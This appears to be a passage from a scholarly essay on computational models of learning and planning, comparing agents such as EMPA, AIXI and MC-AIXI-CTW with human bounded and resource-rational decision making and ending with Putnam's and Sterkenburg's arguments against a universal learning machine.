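Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, gave some of this knowledge to an artificial player called EMPA. It assumes that the world consists of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that objects affect one another only on contact. Its hypotheses are descriptions of games in a small language with terms for actions such as pushing, chasing and picking up. With ten kinds of object, the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA updates the probabilities of these games by Bayes' rule and plans with the most probable one. To learn more, it brings together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch.

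EMPA and 300 people played a set of 90 games. Every object was a plain coloured block, so the pictures gave people no clues. Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who finishes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps therefore scores 0.005. EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people in 79 of the 90 games and beat them in about two-thirds of the games. DDQN, a well-known learning algorithm without this starting knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA learned this game as fast as the median person and finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two.

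A factor of ten in either direction is a generous definition of human speed. EMPA also had some advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of having to find them in a picture, and its hypotheses were in the same language the designers used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit the agent's hypotheses less closely.

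EMPA's results fit poorly with the simplicity principle, because EMPA learns about as fast as people without preferring simpler games. It gives every game in its language the same initial probability, and its head start comes from which games that language can describe. People seem to start with even more knowledge than EMPA. They assume that a game has only one way to win, while EMPA may keep looking for others after it has found one.

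More recent agents get their starting knowledge in other ways. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a player that assumes a world of interacting objects and adds new kinds of object and motion as it meets them. In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), a large language model writes the agent's theory of each game as a program. The agent therefore starts with what the language model learned from human writing, which is more like culture than instinct. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes an agent of this kind that builds its own library of concepts, so people don't have to supply them by hand.

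### Inherited knowledge as a universal machine

A defender of AIXI can reply that a newborn still fits the model, because inherited knowledge amounts to a choice of universal machine. AIXI's prior already depends on that choice, and evolution may have given people a machine on which programs about solid objects and falling things are short.

A brain could be such a machine in principle, apart from its limited memory and precision. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly, 2025) shows that a code used in models of human thinking, which represents symbols as long lists of numbers, can express a complete programming language. The reply also fits the fact that people can learn when their expectations fail. EMPA could never learn that one object was moving another from a distance, because its language cannot describe such a game, whereas a universal machine gives some weight to every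 computable environment.

The choice of machine could matter a great deal for human prediction. The defender might add that it hardly matters, because translating between machines takes only a fixed number of bits, but for people that number could be enormous. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so up to about six billion bits of the machine could have come from evolution. If one per cent of those concerned what to expect of the world, that would be 60 million bits. A life of 30,000 days has only about 43 million minutes, so Solomonoff's bound would guarantee nothing for a person who made one prediction a minute.

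The reply's bigger weakness is that it fits almost anything. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI will follow nearly any policy if it has a suitable machine. If babies expected objects to vanish when nobody looked at them, a defender could choose a machine on which worlds with vanishing objects have the shortest programs. The comparison with AIXI would still hold, but only the choice of machine would explain what babies expect. To find out why people have the machine they do, we would have to study evolution and child development rather than Hutter's formula.

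Psychologists can avoid this problem by fixing the machine before they look at the behaviour it should predict. *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2012) measures complexity for a particular observer and holds that "the choice of the machine is not free", because it has to reflect what that observer knows about the world. Suppose she sees a lottery produce the same number twice in a row. Given what she knows about lotteries, producing the pair takes two separate draws, but she can describe it with one number. The difference in complexity between producing the pair and describing it measures how unexpected the result is to her.

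Planton and colleagues' code is a better example. The team first developed it for remembering locations on an octagon, where it predicted the performance of educated adults, young children and Amazonian people without schooling. They then simplified it for tones. This makes it much more impressive than if they had designed it to fit the tones. But the code covers only repetition and alternation, and no one has specified a single machine for everything a baby expects.

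### Partly informed planners

An agent that starts out nearly certain of the truth behaves almost exactly like an informed planner. On her first morning at work, the printer doesn't test whether paper falls when she drops it, and she plans as though she knew the answer. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a new goal with little or no extra learning, as we would expect of a planner that knew how the game worked.

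Players of Dubey and colleagues' game behaved like learners with a strong prior about gravity that they could still revise. When the game was rotated so that gravity pulled sideways, people took about 3 minutes to finish instead of 1.8. Learners with no prior knowledge would have found both versions equally easy, and planners who were certain that things fall downwards would have kept making the same mistakes.

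Teaching can make people more like planners. If the foreman correctly tells the printer that half of all old presses are worn, her prior of one half is no longer a guess. Tsividis and colleagues note that people learn a game more efficiently by watching an experienced player or reading instructions than by playing alone.

This extends Lucas's defence of the informed planner, because people can use knowledge that others gained by experience. Someone who takes out only two mortgages in her life can follow rules that her parents and her bank learned from many more. But those rules reflect past conditions, so parents who saw house prices rise for thirty years may teach her that prices never fall. Knowledge inherited through evolution has the same limitation. This matters less for gravity, which hasn't changed, than for interest rates, which didn't exist for most of human history.

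Inherited knowledge can also stop people from exploring. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in the empty space around them. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. An informed planner would have known about the hidden rewards and collected them first. The players acted as if they already knew the game, and their assumption would have been right in most games with a princess.

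## Limited computation and the agents designed for it

An agent can know exactly how its environment works and still not know what to do. A chess player who knows the rules knows what each legal move does to the board. The rules don't specify how her opponent will play, but they determine which move is best against perfect replies, so in principle she could find that move by backward induction. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that chess would be trivial with infinite computing power, because a program could follow every possible game to its end.

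Suppose every chess position offers 30 legal moves. Looking five moves ahead for each side means checking 30¹⁰ positions, or about 590 trillion. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, calculated 200 million positions a second. At that rate, the search would take 34 days, and looking ten moves ahead for each side would take 55 trillion years. Real programs skip many of these positions but still examine only a small part of the game. Old chess programs play much better on modern hardware, according to the same paper. Since their knowledge of chess hasn't changed, a shortage of computation must have limited their play.

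A beginner also gets better by playing, although she already knows the rules. After a few thousand games she spots common threats at a glance. An informed planner would learn nothing from those games. AIXI would have to learn the rules and its opponents' habits, but once it knew them it would play perfectly. Both models assume unlimited computation, although AIXI needs far more of it than the planner does. So neither explains why a person's thousandth game is better than her hundredth.

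*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared the moves of chess experts with those of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The experts departed from the program's choices more often when they had less time left, and also on moves they had thought about for longer. The longer thought probably didn't cause the departures on those moves. The paper suggests that experts see the best continuation very quickly in most positions and recognise the critical ones that need more time, so they spend longest on the hardest moves.

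### How hard it is to plan

Hutter gives another case in which knowledge isn't enough. A salesman knows the distances between all the cities he has to visit and needs to find the shortest route. Hutter's informed planner gives the right answer immediately, because it checks every route internally. Hutter calls this "solution" unacceptable in practice. If the printer's van has to visit 20 customers and return to the shop, there are about 1.2 billion billion possible routes. A computer that checked 200 million a second would need 193 years, but a driver with a map can find a decent route in minutes.

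Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the problem gets bigger. Leike and Hutter collect the results for planning. If the planner can see the current state, as when the printer can feel whether the rollers are hot, the work grows at a manageable rate with the number of states (the problem is P-complete). But the number of states can be enormous, as it is in chess or in Moll's economy, where the state includes everybody's wealth.

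If the planner can't see the state, the problem is much harder. Even deciding whether some policy earns more than a given amount is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. If there is no limit on the number of steps to plan for, the problem is undecidable, which means no program can solve every case.

The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if the agent's actions never change the hidden state and only provide information about it. A learner faces this version of the problem when, for example, a printer wonders whether her press is sound or worn. Working out the best way to explore can therefore be infeasible even with a finite list of hypotheses. These are worst-case results, and particular problems can be easy, like the bandit game in Amsterdam, which a computer could solve completely.

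A planner that must find the very best action may also never reach a decision. If two actions are worth exactly the same, it can calculate their values to more and more decimal places without ever finding out that they are equal. It can avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small fixed margin of the best, because it can stop calculating once its error is small enough. Leike and Hutter show that such a nearly optimal informed planner is computable, given unlimited time.

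### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI would still be uncomputable if it only had to choose a nearly best action. Suppose a short program, which has a lot of weight in AIXI's prior, has run for a year without producing an observation. It might produce one tomorrow or run forever without producing any. AIXI's forecast depends on which is true, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this.

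A computer could instead run all the programs in parallel and keep revising its choice of action as more of them produced output. Leike and Hutter prove that for a nearly optimal version of AIXI, these choices eventually settle on a good action, although nobody can tell when they have settled. They call such an agent limit computable. Leike and Hutter think an ideal must be at least limit computable to be useful in practical research, and they show that exact AIXI, as usually defined with an infinite lifetime, is not.

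Genewein and colleagues point out that the average reward AIXI maximises can't be computed either. So a psychologist can't calculate how far a player fell short of AIXI, although Sims and colleagues did calculate how much players of the Harvard game lost compared with an informed planner.

Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) describes AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most time t per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl accepts only programs that it can prove never overestimate the reward, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. By AIXI's measure of value, it does at least as well as any program within those limits that has a short enough proof of this kind.

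AIXItl's running time for each action is proportional to

2^l × t

because it runs every program. If l is 100 bits, about as much as twelve typed characters, it has more than 10³⁰ programs to run. At a microsecond each, it would need about 40 million billion years to choose one action. Before it starts, it also has to search for the proofs, and that takes exponentially longer as the permitted proofs get longer.

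AIXItl is a poor model of an agent with limited time because it takes vastly longer than t to match programs that run in time t. Even with l at 20 bits, it would need about a million times as long as those programs. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reviews a later design by Susumu Katayama that may be stronger than AIXItl but has the same problem with running time.

### A version of AIXI that runs

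The problem of approximating AIXI in practice is not solved, since *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still calls it a key area of interest. But MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that Joel Veness and his co-authors describe in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), shows how much of AIXI can run on a real computer.

The program greatly shortens AIXI's list of hypotheses. Each of its hypotheses predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent bits, usually no more than 96. Like AIXI, the program averages over its whole list and gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. A method called context tree weighting makes this average quick to calculate, and the calculation doesn't slow down as the agent gets older.

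The program also limits its planning. It looks two to twelve actions ahead, depending on the game, and samples possible futures instead of checking them all. It takes more samples of actions that look promising. Veness and his co-authors didn't tell the program the rules of the games, but it came close to optimal play in eight of them. The table lists the resources it needed in four of the games.

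| Game | Actions taken while learning | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The amount of learning a game requires varies separately from the amount of thinking. The tiger game, which Cambridge's engineers played, needs a long search because the agent has to decide how often to listen. The poker game needs very little search but a huge amount of experience. In a harder version of the tiger game, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting down but must stand up to open a door. The program averaged 3.97 points per action in this version, but −0.97 when the team replaced its planner with one that compared only first moves and assumed random play afterwards.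 In most of the other games the simpler planner did just as well, so an accurate model of the game mattered more there than planning several steps ahead.

The largest test was a version of Pacman in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The program learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Each move takes 26 bits to record, so the program's predictions were limited to fewer than four moves of history, which may explain some of the erratic movement.

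Hutter wrote in 2012 that results like these had finally silenced the criticism that his approach was only a theory. The results do show that one program can learn very different games. But half a million moves is a lot of practice for noughts and crosses, and the program is fast because of restrictions that AIXI doesn't have. A program with a memory of 96 bits could not learn that a lever gives a reward on every thousandth pull, although AIXI eventually would.

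The restrictions also changed how MC-AIXI-CTW explores. Unlike AIXI, it looks only a few steps ahead and can't count the benefits of information that arrive later, so its designers also made it act at random. In the tiger game, 99 per cent of its first actions were random, and after 10,000 actions about 36 per cent still were. Random exploration looked wasteful by the standard of the optimal learner in the horizon task, but it makes sense for an agent that can't look far enough ahead to see the value of information.

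### Simon's bounded rationality

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with rational behaviour that real organisms could manage, given their information, computing capacity and environment. His best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option found that is good enough. He disliked that economists had come to study choices without asking about the reasoning behind them.

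Leonard Savage saw the same problem in his own theory of rational choice. He imagined a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from mathematics, so the theory requires her to know it, and she would have to compute it even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory to allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. He suspected, but could not prove, that this would lead to paradox. One reason for concern is that deciding whether a calculation is worthwhile takes another calculation, which also requires time and effort.

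Sent (1997), in *Sargent versus Simon*, argues that Sargent and Simon interpreted Simon's term "bounded rationality" very differently, and notes that both this idea and rational expectations came from what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Sargent's econometrician agents have to estimate how the economy works, but they can run regressions and plan from the results without effort, so they are limited mainly in what they know. Simon's people would still be limited in what they could work out if they knew the true probabilities, as chess players are even when they know the rules.

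### Deciding how long to think

Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, tries to make Simon's idea exact. A way of deciding is resource-rational if it makes the best use of the mind's limited time and computation. In *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, Lieder writes this as a choice among the strategies h that a particular brain can carry out:

h* = argmax over h of { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }

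The first term is the expected utility of the decisions that the strategy produces. The second is the expected cost of the time and mental resources it uses, measured by what else the person could have done with them. If time is the only cost, this becomes

h* = argmax over h of { E[R] − γ E[T] }

where R is the reward, T is the time the strategy takes, and γ is the value of a unit of time.

Suppose someone can choose one of many bets. Each pays a fixed sum between 0 and 25 cents, with every amount equally likely. She has to read and think about a bet to find out what it pays, and this costs her the equivalent of 1 cent. If the best bet she has found so far pays x cents, the next one has a probability of (25 − x)/25 of being better, and if it is better, it pays (25 − x)/2 cents more on average. Looking at one more bet is therefore worth

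(25 − x)² / 50 cents

If her best bet so far pays 10 cents, another look is worth 4.5 cents and she should continue. If it pays 18 cents, another look is worth 0.98 cents, slightly less than it costs, so she should stop. If she is in a hurry and each look costs her 4 cents, she should accept any bet that pays at least 11 cents. So she should satisfice, and she can use the formula to work out which bets are good enough.

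An informed planner would already know what every bet pays and would take the best one. Lieder's algorithm found a rule for people who have to look up the payoffs, in a task where each bet's payoff depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Someone following the rule checks only what each bet pays for the most likely colour and takes the first bet that pays enough. When looking up a payoff cost 1 cent and the top payoff was 25 cents, the best threshold was about 16 cents. Nobody had described this rule before. In a later experiment, people used it very often in the environments where it was resource-rational.

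Lieder also addresses the worry about deciding how to decide. He proposes that people learn from experience to use simple features of a problem to predict how long each strategy will take and how well it will work. Someone sorting cards might choose a method after glancing at how many there are and whether they are already nearly in order. Such predictions take little time, but they can be wrong. In three experiments, people who at first thought too little or too much learned to correct this, and people became better at fitting their strategy to the problem.

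*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) cites evidence from outside the laboratory, a finding by Russek and colleagues that chess players spend more time on positions where further computation is more valuable. It also notes that thinking longer has an added disadvantage in chess, because the opponent can use that time to prepare without running down her own clock.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the formula. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) studied strong players in fast online games and found that they thought longest when the best moves differed in value by about a tenth of a pawn. Choosing the worse of two such moves does little harm, so a player who knew how close they were should just pick one. The players had to think to find out how close the moves were, but some of them probably kept comparing after it had stopped being worthwhile.

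Limited players also have to consider how much thinking a move will require later. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) defines the value of a computation as how much it is expected to increase the values of the available actions. Its example is a chess player short of time who avoids a complicated move because she won't be able to work through what follows. A perfect planner would rate the move only by its result with best play.

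*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) finds that this difference affects results. It studied positions that a chess program rates as equal but in which one side does better in games between people. After controlling for the type and stage of the game, players on the side that tends to do worse took about 67 per cent longer over their moves. The program's rating does not measure how hard a position is to play.

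### How resource-rational people are

Lieder estimates that human decision-making is on average at most 88 per cent as resource-rational as it could be. He used the task with bets and coloured balls, in which people uncover the payoffs one at a time, so the researcher can see which information they used. An algorithm searched for the strategies that best balance reward against the amount of thinking required in several versions of the task, and Lieder compared people's decisions with those strategies. The figure is an upper limit because the algorithm may have missed better strategies, and people would score lower against those.

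The score applies to one kind of decision, and it could be very different for choosing a mortgage. It also depends on the penalty that the researcher assigns to each look. If looking is more tiring than the researcher assumes, someone who stops early is deciding better than her score indicates.

### Learning with limited capacity

In most of Lieder's examples, people know the problem and have to decide how hard to think about it. A learner with limited capacity also has to decide what is worth learning. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* (2024), let such a learner aim for something easier than the best action. They call this its learning target, χ, and measure how hard it is to learn in bits. If the learner has a capacity of R bits, it chooses the target that gives the highest expected utility:

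D(R) = max over χ of E[U(χ, ω)], subject to I(ω; χ) ≤ R

Here ω is the unknown environment, U is the utility of acting on the target in that environment, and I(ω; χ) is how much the learner has to find out about the environment to identify the target.

The earlier example with 101 levers shows why this helps. Finding the lever that pays £1 takes about 6.6 bits of information and brings an extra penny per pull, while choosing the 99p lever requires no information. Thompson sampling lost about £50 searching for the £1 lever. Arumugam and colleagues modify the algorithm to act on the easier target instead. With a small enough capacity, the modified learner would take the 99p lever from the start and lose £1 over 100 pulls.

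This explains well why a person with one week to learn a job doesn't look for the perfect way to do it. But it assumes that a target that takes more bits to learn is more tiring to learn, which doesn't hold in chess. A player who knows the rules is uncertain only about her opponent's habits. If she assumes that her opponent plays perfectly, the best move takes no bits to learn, so by this account even a learner with zero capacity could play it. Bits measure the information a learner has to acquire and leave out the computation she needs to find the move.

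### Learning from thought and from results

In *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, Ilut and Valchev (2024) model an agent who knows the environment perfectly, including all the probabilities, but doesn't know the best policy, much as a chess player can know the rules without knowing the best move. They find it odd that economists need sophisticated methods to solve such problems even approximately, while the people in their models always know the exact answer.

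The agent tries to estimate Q(a, s), the total value of taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. It starts with an uncertain estimate for every action and state, and it expects similar actions in similar states to have similar values. It can improve these estimates by reasoning, which takes effort, or by seeing how its past actions turned out. Reasoning helps by reducing uncertainty, and the agent stops when more reasoning wouldn't be worth the effort.

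How much the agent learns from a result depends on how much it has already thought. In the simplest kind of Bayesian updating, the estimate moves towards a new result by the fraction

v / (v + n)

where v is the variance of the agent's own estimate and n is the variance of the noise in the result. Suppose both are 4. The estimate then moves halfway towards the result. If the agent first reasons until its own variance is only 1, the same result moves the estimate a fifth of the way. So a chess player who has analysed an opening carefully should be less discouraged by one loss with it than a player who tried it on a whim.

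The agent also acts more randomly when it is uncertain, because it has more to gain from experimenting, and it becomes more consistent as it learns. This is one reason someone who knows the rules of a game might still improve with practice and try different things along the way, while a perfectly calculating planner would do neither.

The assumptions of Ilut and Valchev's framework fit earlier evidence that people deliberate mainly when they are uncertain. But only reasoning takes the agent any effort. It effortlessly updates its beliefs about every action in every state and tracks how all those beliefs are related. That may be more than most people could do, so the model still relies on effortless calculation, though at a different step.

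### Simple rules from general principles

Some learners keep no model of the world. Huttegger, in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), examines rules that use only the payoffs an agent has received and ignore what state the world was in. The basic rule makes more successful actions more likely. In one common version, the agent adds each payoff to the score of the action that produced it and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its score.

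Suppose the printer starts with a score of 20 for both speeds. A clean fast run earns £20, which raises the score for high speed to 40, so she chooses it two-thirds of the time. If she then runs slowly and earns £16, the scores are 40 and 36, and she chooses high speed about 53 per cent of the time. She never has to calculate the probability of a jam or plan ahead.

Huttegger argues that this rule and Bayesian learning follow from similar principles. One is the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the relative chances of choosing two options don't depend on which other options are available. If the printer is twice as likely to choose high speed as low, adding a medium speed should leave that ratio unchanged. Another principle is that the order of experiences shouldn't matter. The printer ends up with scores of 40 and 36 whether the fast run or the slow run came first.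 The Bayesian rule for button B has the same property, because its estimate depends only on the number of successes and failures. Huttegger concludes that highly rational and boundedly rational learners differ mainly in the information they use.

This defends simple learners regardless of how closely they imitate AIXI, but it doesn't make the rule a good description of people. The participants in Hertwig's experiment gave more weight to later draws, so the order of experience did matter to them. The rule also predicts that a jam, which pays nothing, leaves the printer just as likely to run fast as before. If she slows down after one jam, she is using information about the press that the rule leaves out.

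An agent may apply consistent principles to its limited information and still choose badly because it threw away something important. Huttegger accepts that many bounded rules don't maximise expected utility.

### Whether costs can excuse anything

If a theory includes a cost of thinking, a researcher may be able to make any choice count as rational by adjusting that cost. Suppose the frightened printer always runs a sound press slowly and loses £3 a job. Her behaviour is resource-rational if we assume that even considering a higher speed costs her more than she could ever gain from it. A researcher could justify the behaviour of Arumugam and colleagues' learner in the same way by setting its capacity to zero bits, and that of Ilut and Valchev's agent by setting a very high cost of reasoning.

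Lieder's method has five steps: describe the problem, assume what the mind can do and how much effort that takes, find the best strategy within those limits, compare its predictions with people's behaviour, and revise the assumptions if the predictions are wrong. A researcher who kept revising the assumptions would eventually make the model fit almost any behaviour. But Lieder says the researcher may stop while people still differ from the model, provided the assumptions are realistic, and can then conclude that people are falling short.

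The better defence is to predict how behaviour will change. Lieder and his colleagues did this for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just considered. In their model, people start from that number and adjust it step by step. Each step takes time, so it is rational to stop early, while the estimate is still biased. The model predicts that the bias will grow when time matters more and shrink when accuracy matters more. Two experiments confirmed this. A researcher could choose a weight on time that fits the bias in one condition, but that choice would not ensure that the model predicted the direction of both changes correctly. The test is not very demanding, however, because any theory in which people try harder when more is at stake would predict much the same.

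The experiments in which people changed how long they thought are stronger evidence. If the cost of thinking had made their first strategy optimal, they would have had no reason to abandon it. The 88 per cent figure also counts against the objection, since it comes from a model that fixes the costs, and people's decisions still fall short under it.

All of these replies rely on tasks in which the researcher can control or at least estimate how much time and effort thinking takes. For a family choosing a mortgage, a researcher would probably have to infer this from the same choices it is meant to explain.

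## Whether an unattainable agent can be a standard for people

Lieder's standard requires people to do only what their brains can do. AIXI and the informed planner do far more than any brain could, and we don't normally criticise people for failing to do the impossible. Field (2021), in *Book Review*, wonders whether ideal rationality is worth caring about if ordinary thinkers can't achieve it.

Savage's bet on a digit of π showed that the laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth. *Settling the Unsettled* points out that most people would give an unproven mathematical theorem a probability of 50 per cent, and it seems harsh to call them irrational for that. AIXI and the planner are both certain of every logical truth, and the planner also knows the true jam rate of a press. By Benjamin Friedman's argument, a new printer isn't irrational just because she doesn't know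 this rate. That makes the planner a poor standard for what she should believe, though it may still be a standard for how well she plans with the beliefs she has.

### Measuring how far people fall short

Psychologists have found that people often violate the laws of probability, and many concluded that humans are fundamentally irrational. In the WashU interview *Close Enough?*, the philosopher Julia Staffel replies that rationality comes in degrees, and that we should find out how far people fall short.

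Suppose the printer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her press will jam today and a 90 per cent chance that it won't. She would pay 30p for a ticket worth £1 if it jams and 90p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost her £1.20 and pay back £1 whatever happens. If she lowers the two probabilities to 25 and 85 per cent, her certain loss falls from 20p to 10p. The loss is one measure of how far her beliefs are from being consistent.

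We can also measure accuracy. For each belief, we square the gap between her probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), and then add the two results.

| Belief that it will jam | Belief that it won't | Error if it jams | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 1.300 | 0.100 |
| 25% | 85% | 1.285 | 0.085 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.280 | 0.080 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.320 | 0.720 |

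Moving from the first row to the third makes her more accurate whether or not the press jams. Staffel (2019) argues more generally in *Unsettled Thoughts* that, with a suitable measure of distance, reducing inconsistency improves accuracy in every possible world. The last row is also consistent, but it is much less accurate than her original beliefs if the press doesn't jam, so becoming consistent is sure to improve her accuracy only if she does it in the right way.

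This defends having consistent beliefs, which AIXI and the planner both have. It gives no reason to prefer AIXI's weights to any other consistent weights, and it doesn't require anyone to know the true jam rate.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr has defended a broader project called ideal epistemology. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes it as a search for norms that no real reasoner could satisfy but that could serve as an ideal to approximate. The ideal's value to people then depends on whether getting closer to it helps them.

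### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Suppose the printer has two jobs left, and the rollers of her press heat up if it jams. With cool rollers, the press jams on 19 per cent of fast runs. She has two faults: she believes the rate is 25 per cent, and she looks only one job ahead. She thinks a fast run is worth £15 and a slow one £16, so she runs both jobs slowly and earns £32.

Now somebody tells her the true rate. A fast run is worth £16.20, so she runs the first job fast and ignores the danger of hot rollers. Her expected earnings over the two jobs fall to £30.84. With true beliefs and foresight, she would have run the first job slowly and the second one fast, for £32.20. Correcting only her pessimism left her worse off because it had been making up for her failure to look ahead.

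Economists call this the problem of the second best, and it applies to AIXI too. Without its random actions, Veness's short-sighted program would be more like AIXI, but it would explore too little.

*Unsettled Thoughts* claims only that less irrational beliefs are generally better guides to action, so one unlucky printer doesn't refute it. Her first beliefs were also consistent, though wrong. But the example does count against copying either agent's features one at a time. We can still use the planner to measure how far someone falls short. By that measure the pessimistic printer loses 20p and the better-informed one loses £1.36, which we would want to know before giving her advice.

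### Putnam's diagonal argument

A printer can get closer to the informed planner by keeping records and thinking further ahead. To get closer to AIXI, she would have to get closer to Solomonoff's mixture, and it is less clear what that means.

The mixture has a strong claim to be an ideal. Sterkenburg measures a forecaster's loss in bits: if it gave probability p to what happened, it loses −log₂ p. A probability of one half costs one bit and a quarter costs two. Suppose the mixture includes some computable forecasting method with a starting weight of w. On any sequence whatever, the mixture's total loss exceeds that method's by at most

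−log₂ w

For a weight of 1/1,024, that is ten bits in total. The sequence doesn't have to be computable, so the mixture does nearly as well as any method a computer could follow, even if no computer could reproduce what happens in nature.

Unfortunately, the mixture is not a method that a computer could follow. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that this is unavoidable. His target was Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to write down formal rules for learning from evidence. Putnam argued that a universal rule should meet two conditions. It should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. His proof that no rule can do both works like this:

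1. Take any computable forecaster and ask it for the probability that the next digit will be 1.
2. Write down whichever digit it gives a probability of one half or less. If there is a tie, write 1.
3. Show it that digit and start again.

Because the forecaster is computable, a program can carry out these steps, so the sequence they produce is a computable pattern. But the forecaster never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. It loses at least one bit per digit, while a forecaster that used that program to predict each digit would lose nothing.

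A very simple pattern can defeat a forecaster. The rule for button B estimates the chance of a success as (s + 1)/(n + 2). It starts at one half, so we write 1. It then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so we write 0. That brings the estimate back to one half, and we write 1 again. Continuing this way produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which the rule can never learn. The learner with three hypotheses about a lever picked up this pattern within three pulls, but there is another pattern it can't learn, and the same is true of every other computable learner.

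### Sterkenburg's extension

Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin seemed to have found a way round this. They allowed programs that may stop producing output partway through, and they relaxed the demand for computability so that a computer only had to approach a probability from below, with estimates that never fall. The mixture of everything that meets this weaker demand also meets it, so the mixture is one of the things it combines.

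In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) argued that the escape fails. The mixture gives probabilities to whole sequences, but a forecaster needs the probability of the next digit given the digits so far, which she has to get by dividing one probability by another. If her estimates of both keep rising, their ratio can rise or fall.

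His proof resembles Putnam's. Suppose a computer could approach the forecasts themselves from below. A program could then write ones until the computer's estimate for another 1 passes one half, which has to happen because a universal forecaster learns the pattern "all ones". The program then writes a 0, goes back to writing ones until the estimate passes one half again, writes another 0, and continues in this way. Before every 0, the forecaster gives a 1 the higher probability, so it makes infinitely many mistakes on a computable pattern it was supposed to learn.

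We might relax the demand further by accepting forecasts that are only limit computable, like the choices of a nearly optimal AIXI. Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's argument applies again at this level and at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

None of this affects the informed planner, which has to be right about only one environment. Putnam's proof does not limit how well a computable forecaster can do in a single environment it already knows.

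### What is left of the gold standard

In 1997 Solomonoff suggested that his method could still be a "gold standard" for learners. A programmer can approximate it by limiting how long each program runs, and the approximations converge on the original method as she raises the limit.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg finds little use in the claim that people approximate Solomonoff's method of prediction. For any computable way of predicting, however bad, we can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation of Solomonoff's method. So unless someone fixes the machine in advance, the claim is true whatever people do.

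The advice to get closer to the ideal is not much better. There are infinitely many versions of the ideal, one for each machine, and their appeal is that they all learn every computable pattern. Putnam proved that no approximation can do this. Sterkenburg says the remaining advice is roughly to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he wonders whether reaching it required so much mathematics. He also doubts that Solomonoff's method justifies Occam's razor. The proof that the method learns depends on every hypothesis having some weight, and it would still work if the weights had nothing to do with simplicity.

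This seems right about AIXI as a guide. Considering more hypotheses is sometimes good advice, and it could have helped the printer who had only two hypotheses about her press. But she didn't need AIXI for that advice, and she can't use AIXI to decide which hypotheses to add first when she has time for only three more.

Sterkenburg cites a 2023 argument by the philosopher Sven Neth that AIXI's defenders can't combine two replies they might give to critics. They might answer the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that forecasters with different machines come to agree as data accumulate, and the complaint that the method is uncomputable by saying that we can approximate it. The guarantee of agreement holds for the uncomputable mixtures because none of them rules out anything that another allows. But every computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable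 sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones, so the guarantee doesn't extend to approximations in general.

For example, suppose one forecaster uses the rule for button B, another uses the three hypotheses about the lever, and both watch a light that strictly alternates between on and off. After a thousand turns, the first still puts the chance of "on" close to one half, while the second is almost certain what comes next. The evidence has increased their disagreement about whether the light will alternate for another hundred turns, with the first putting the chance at practically zero and the second at practically one.

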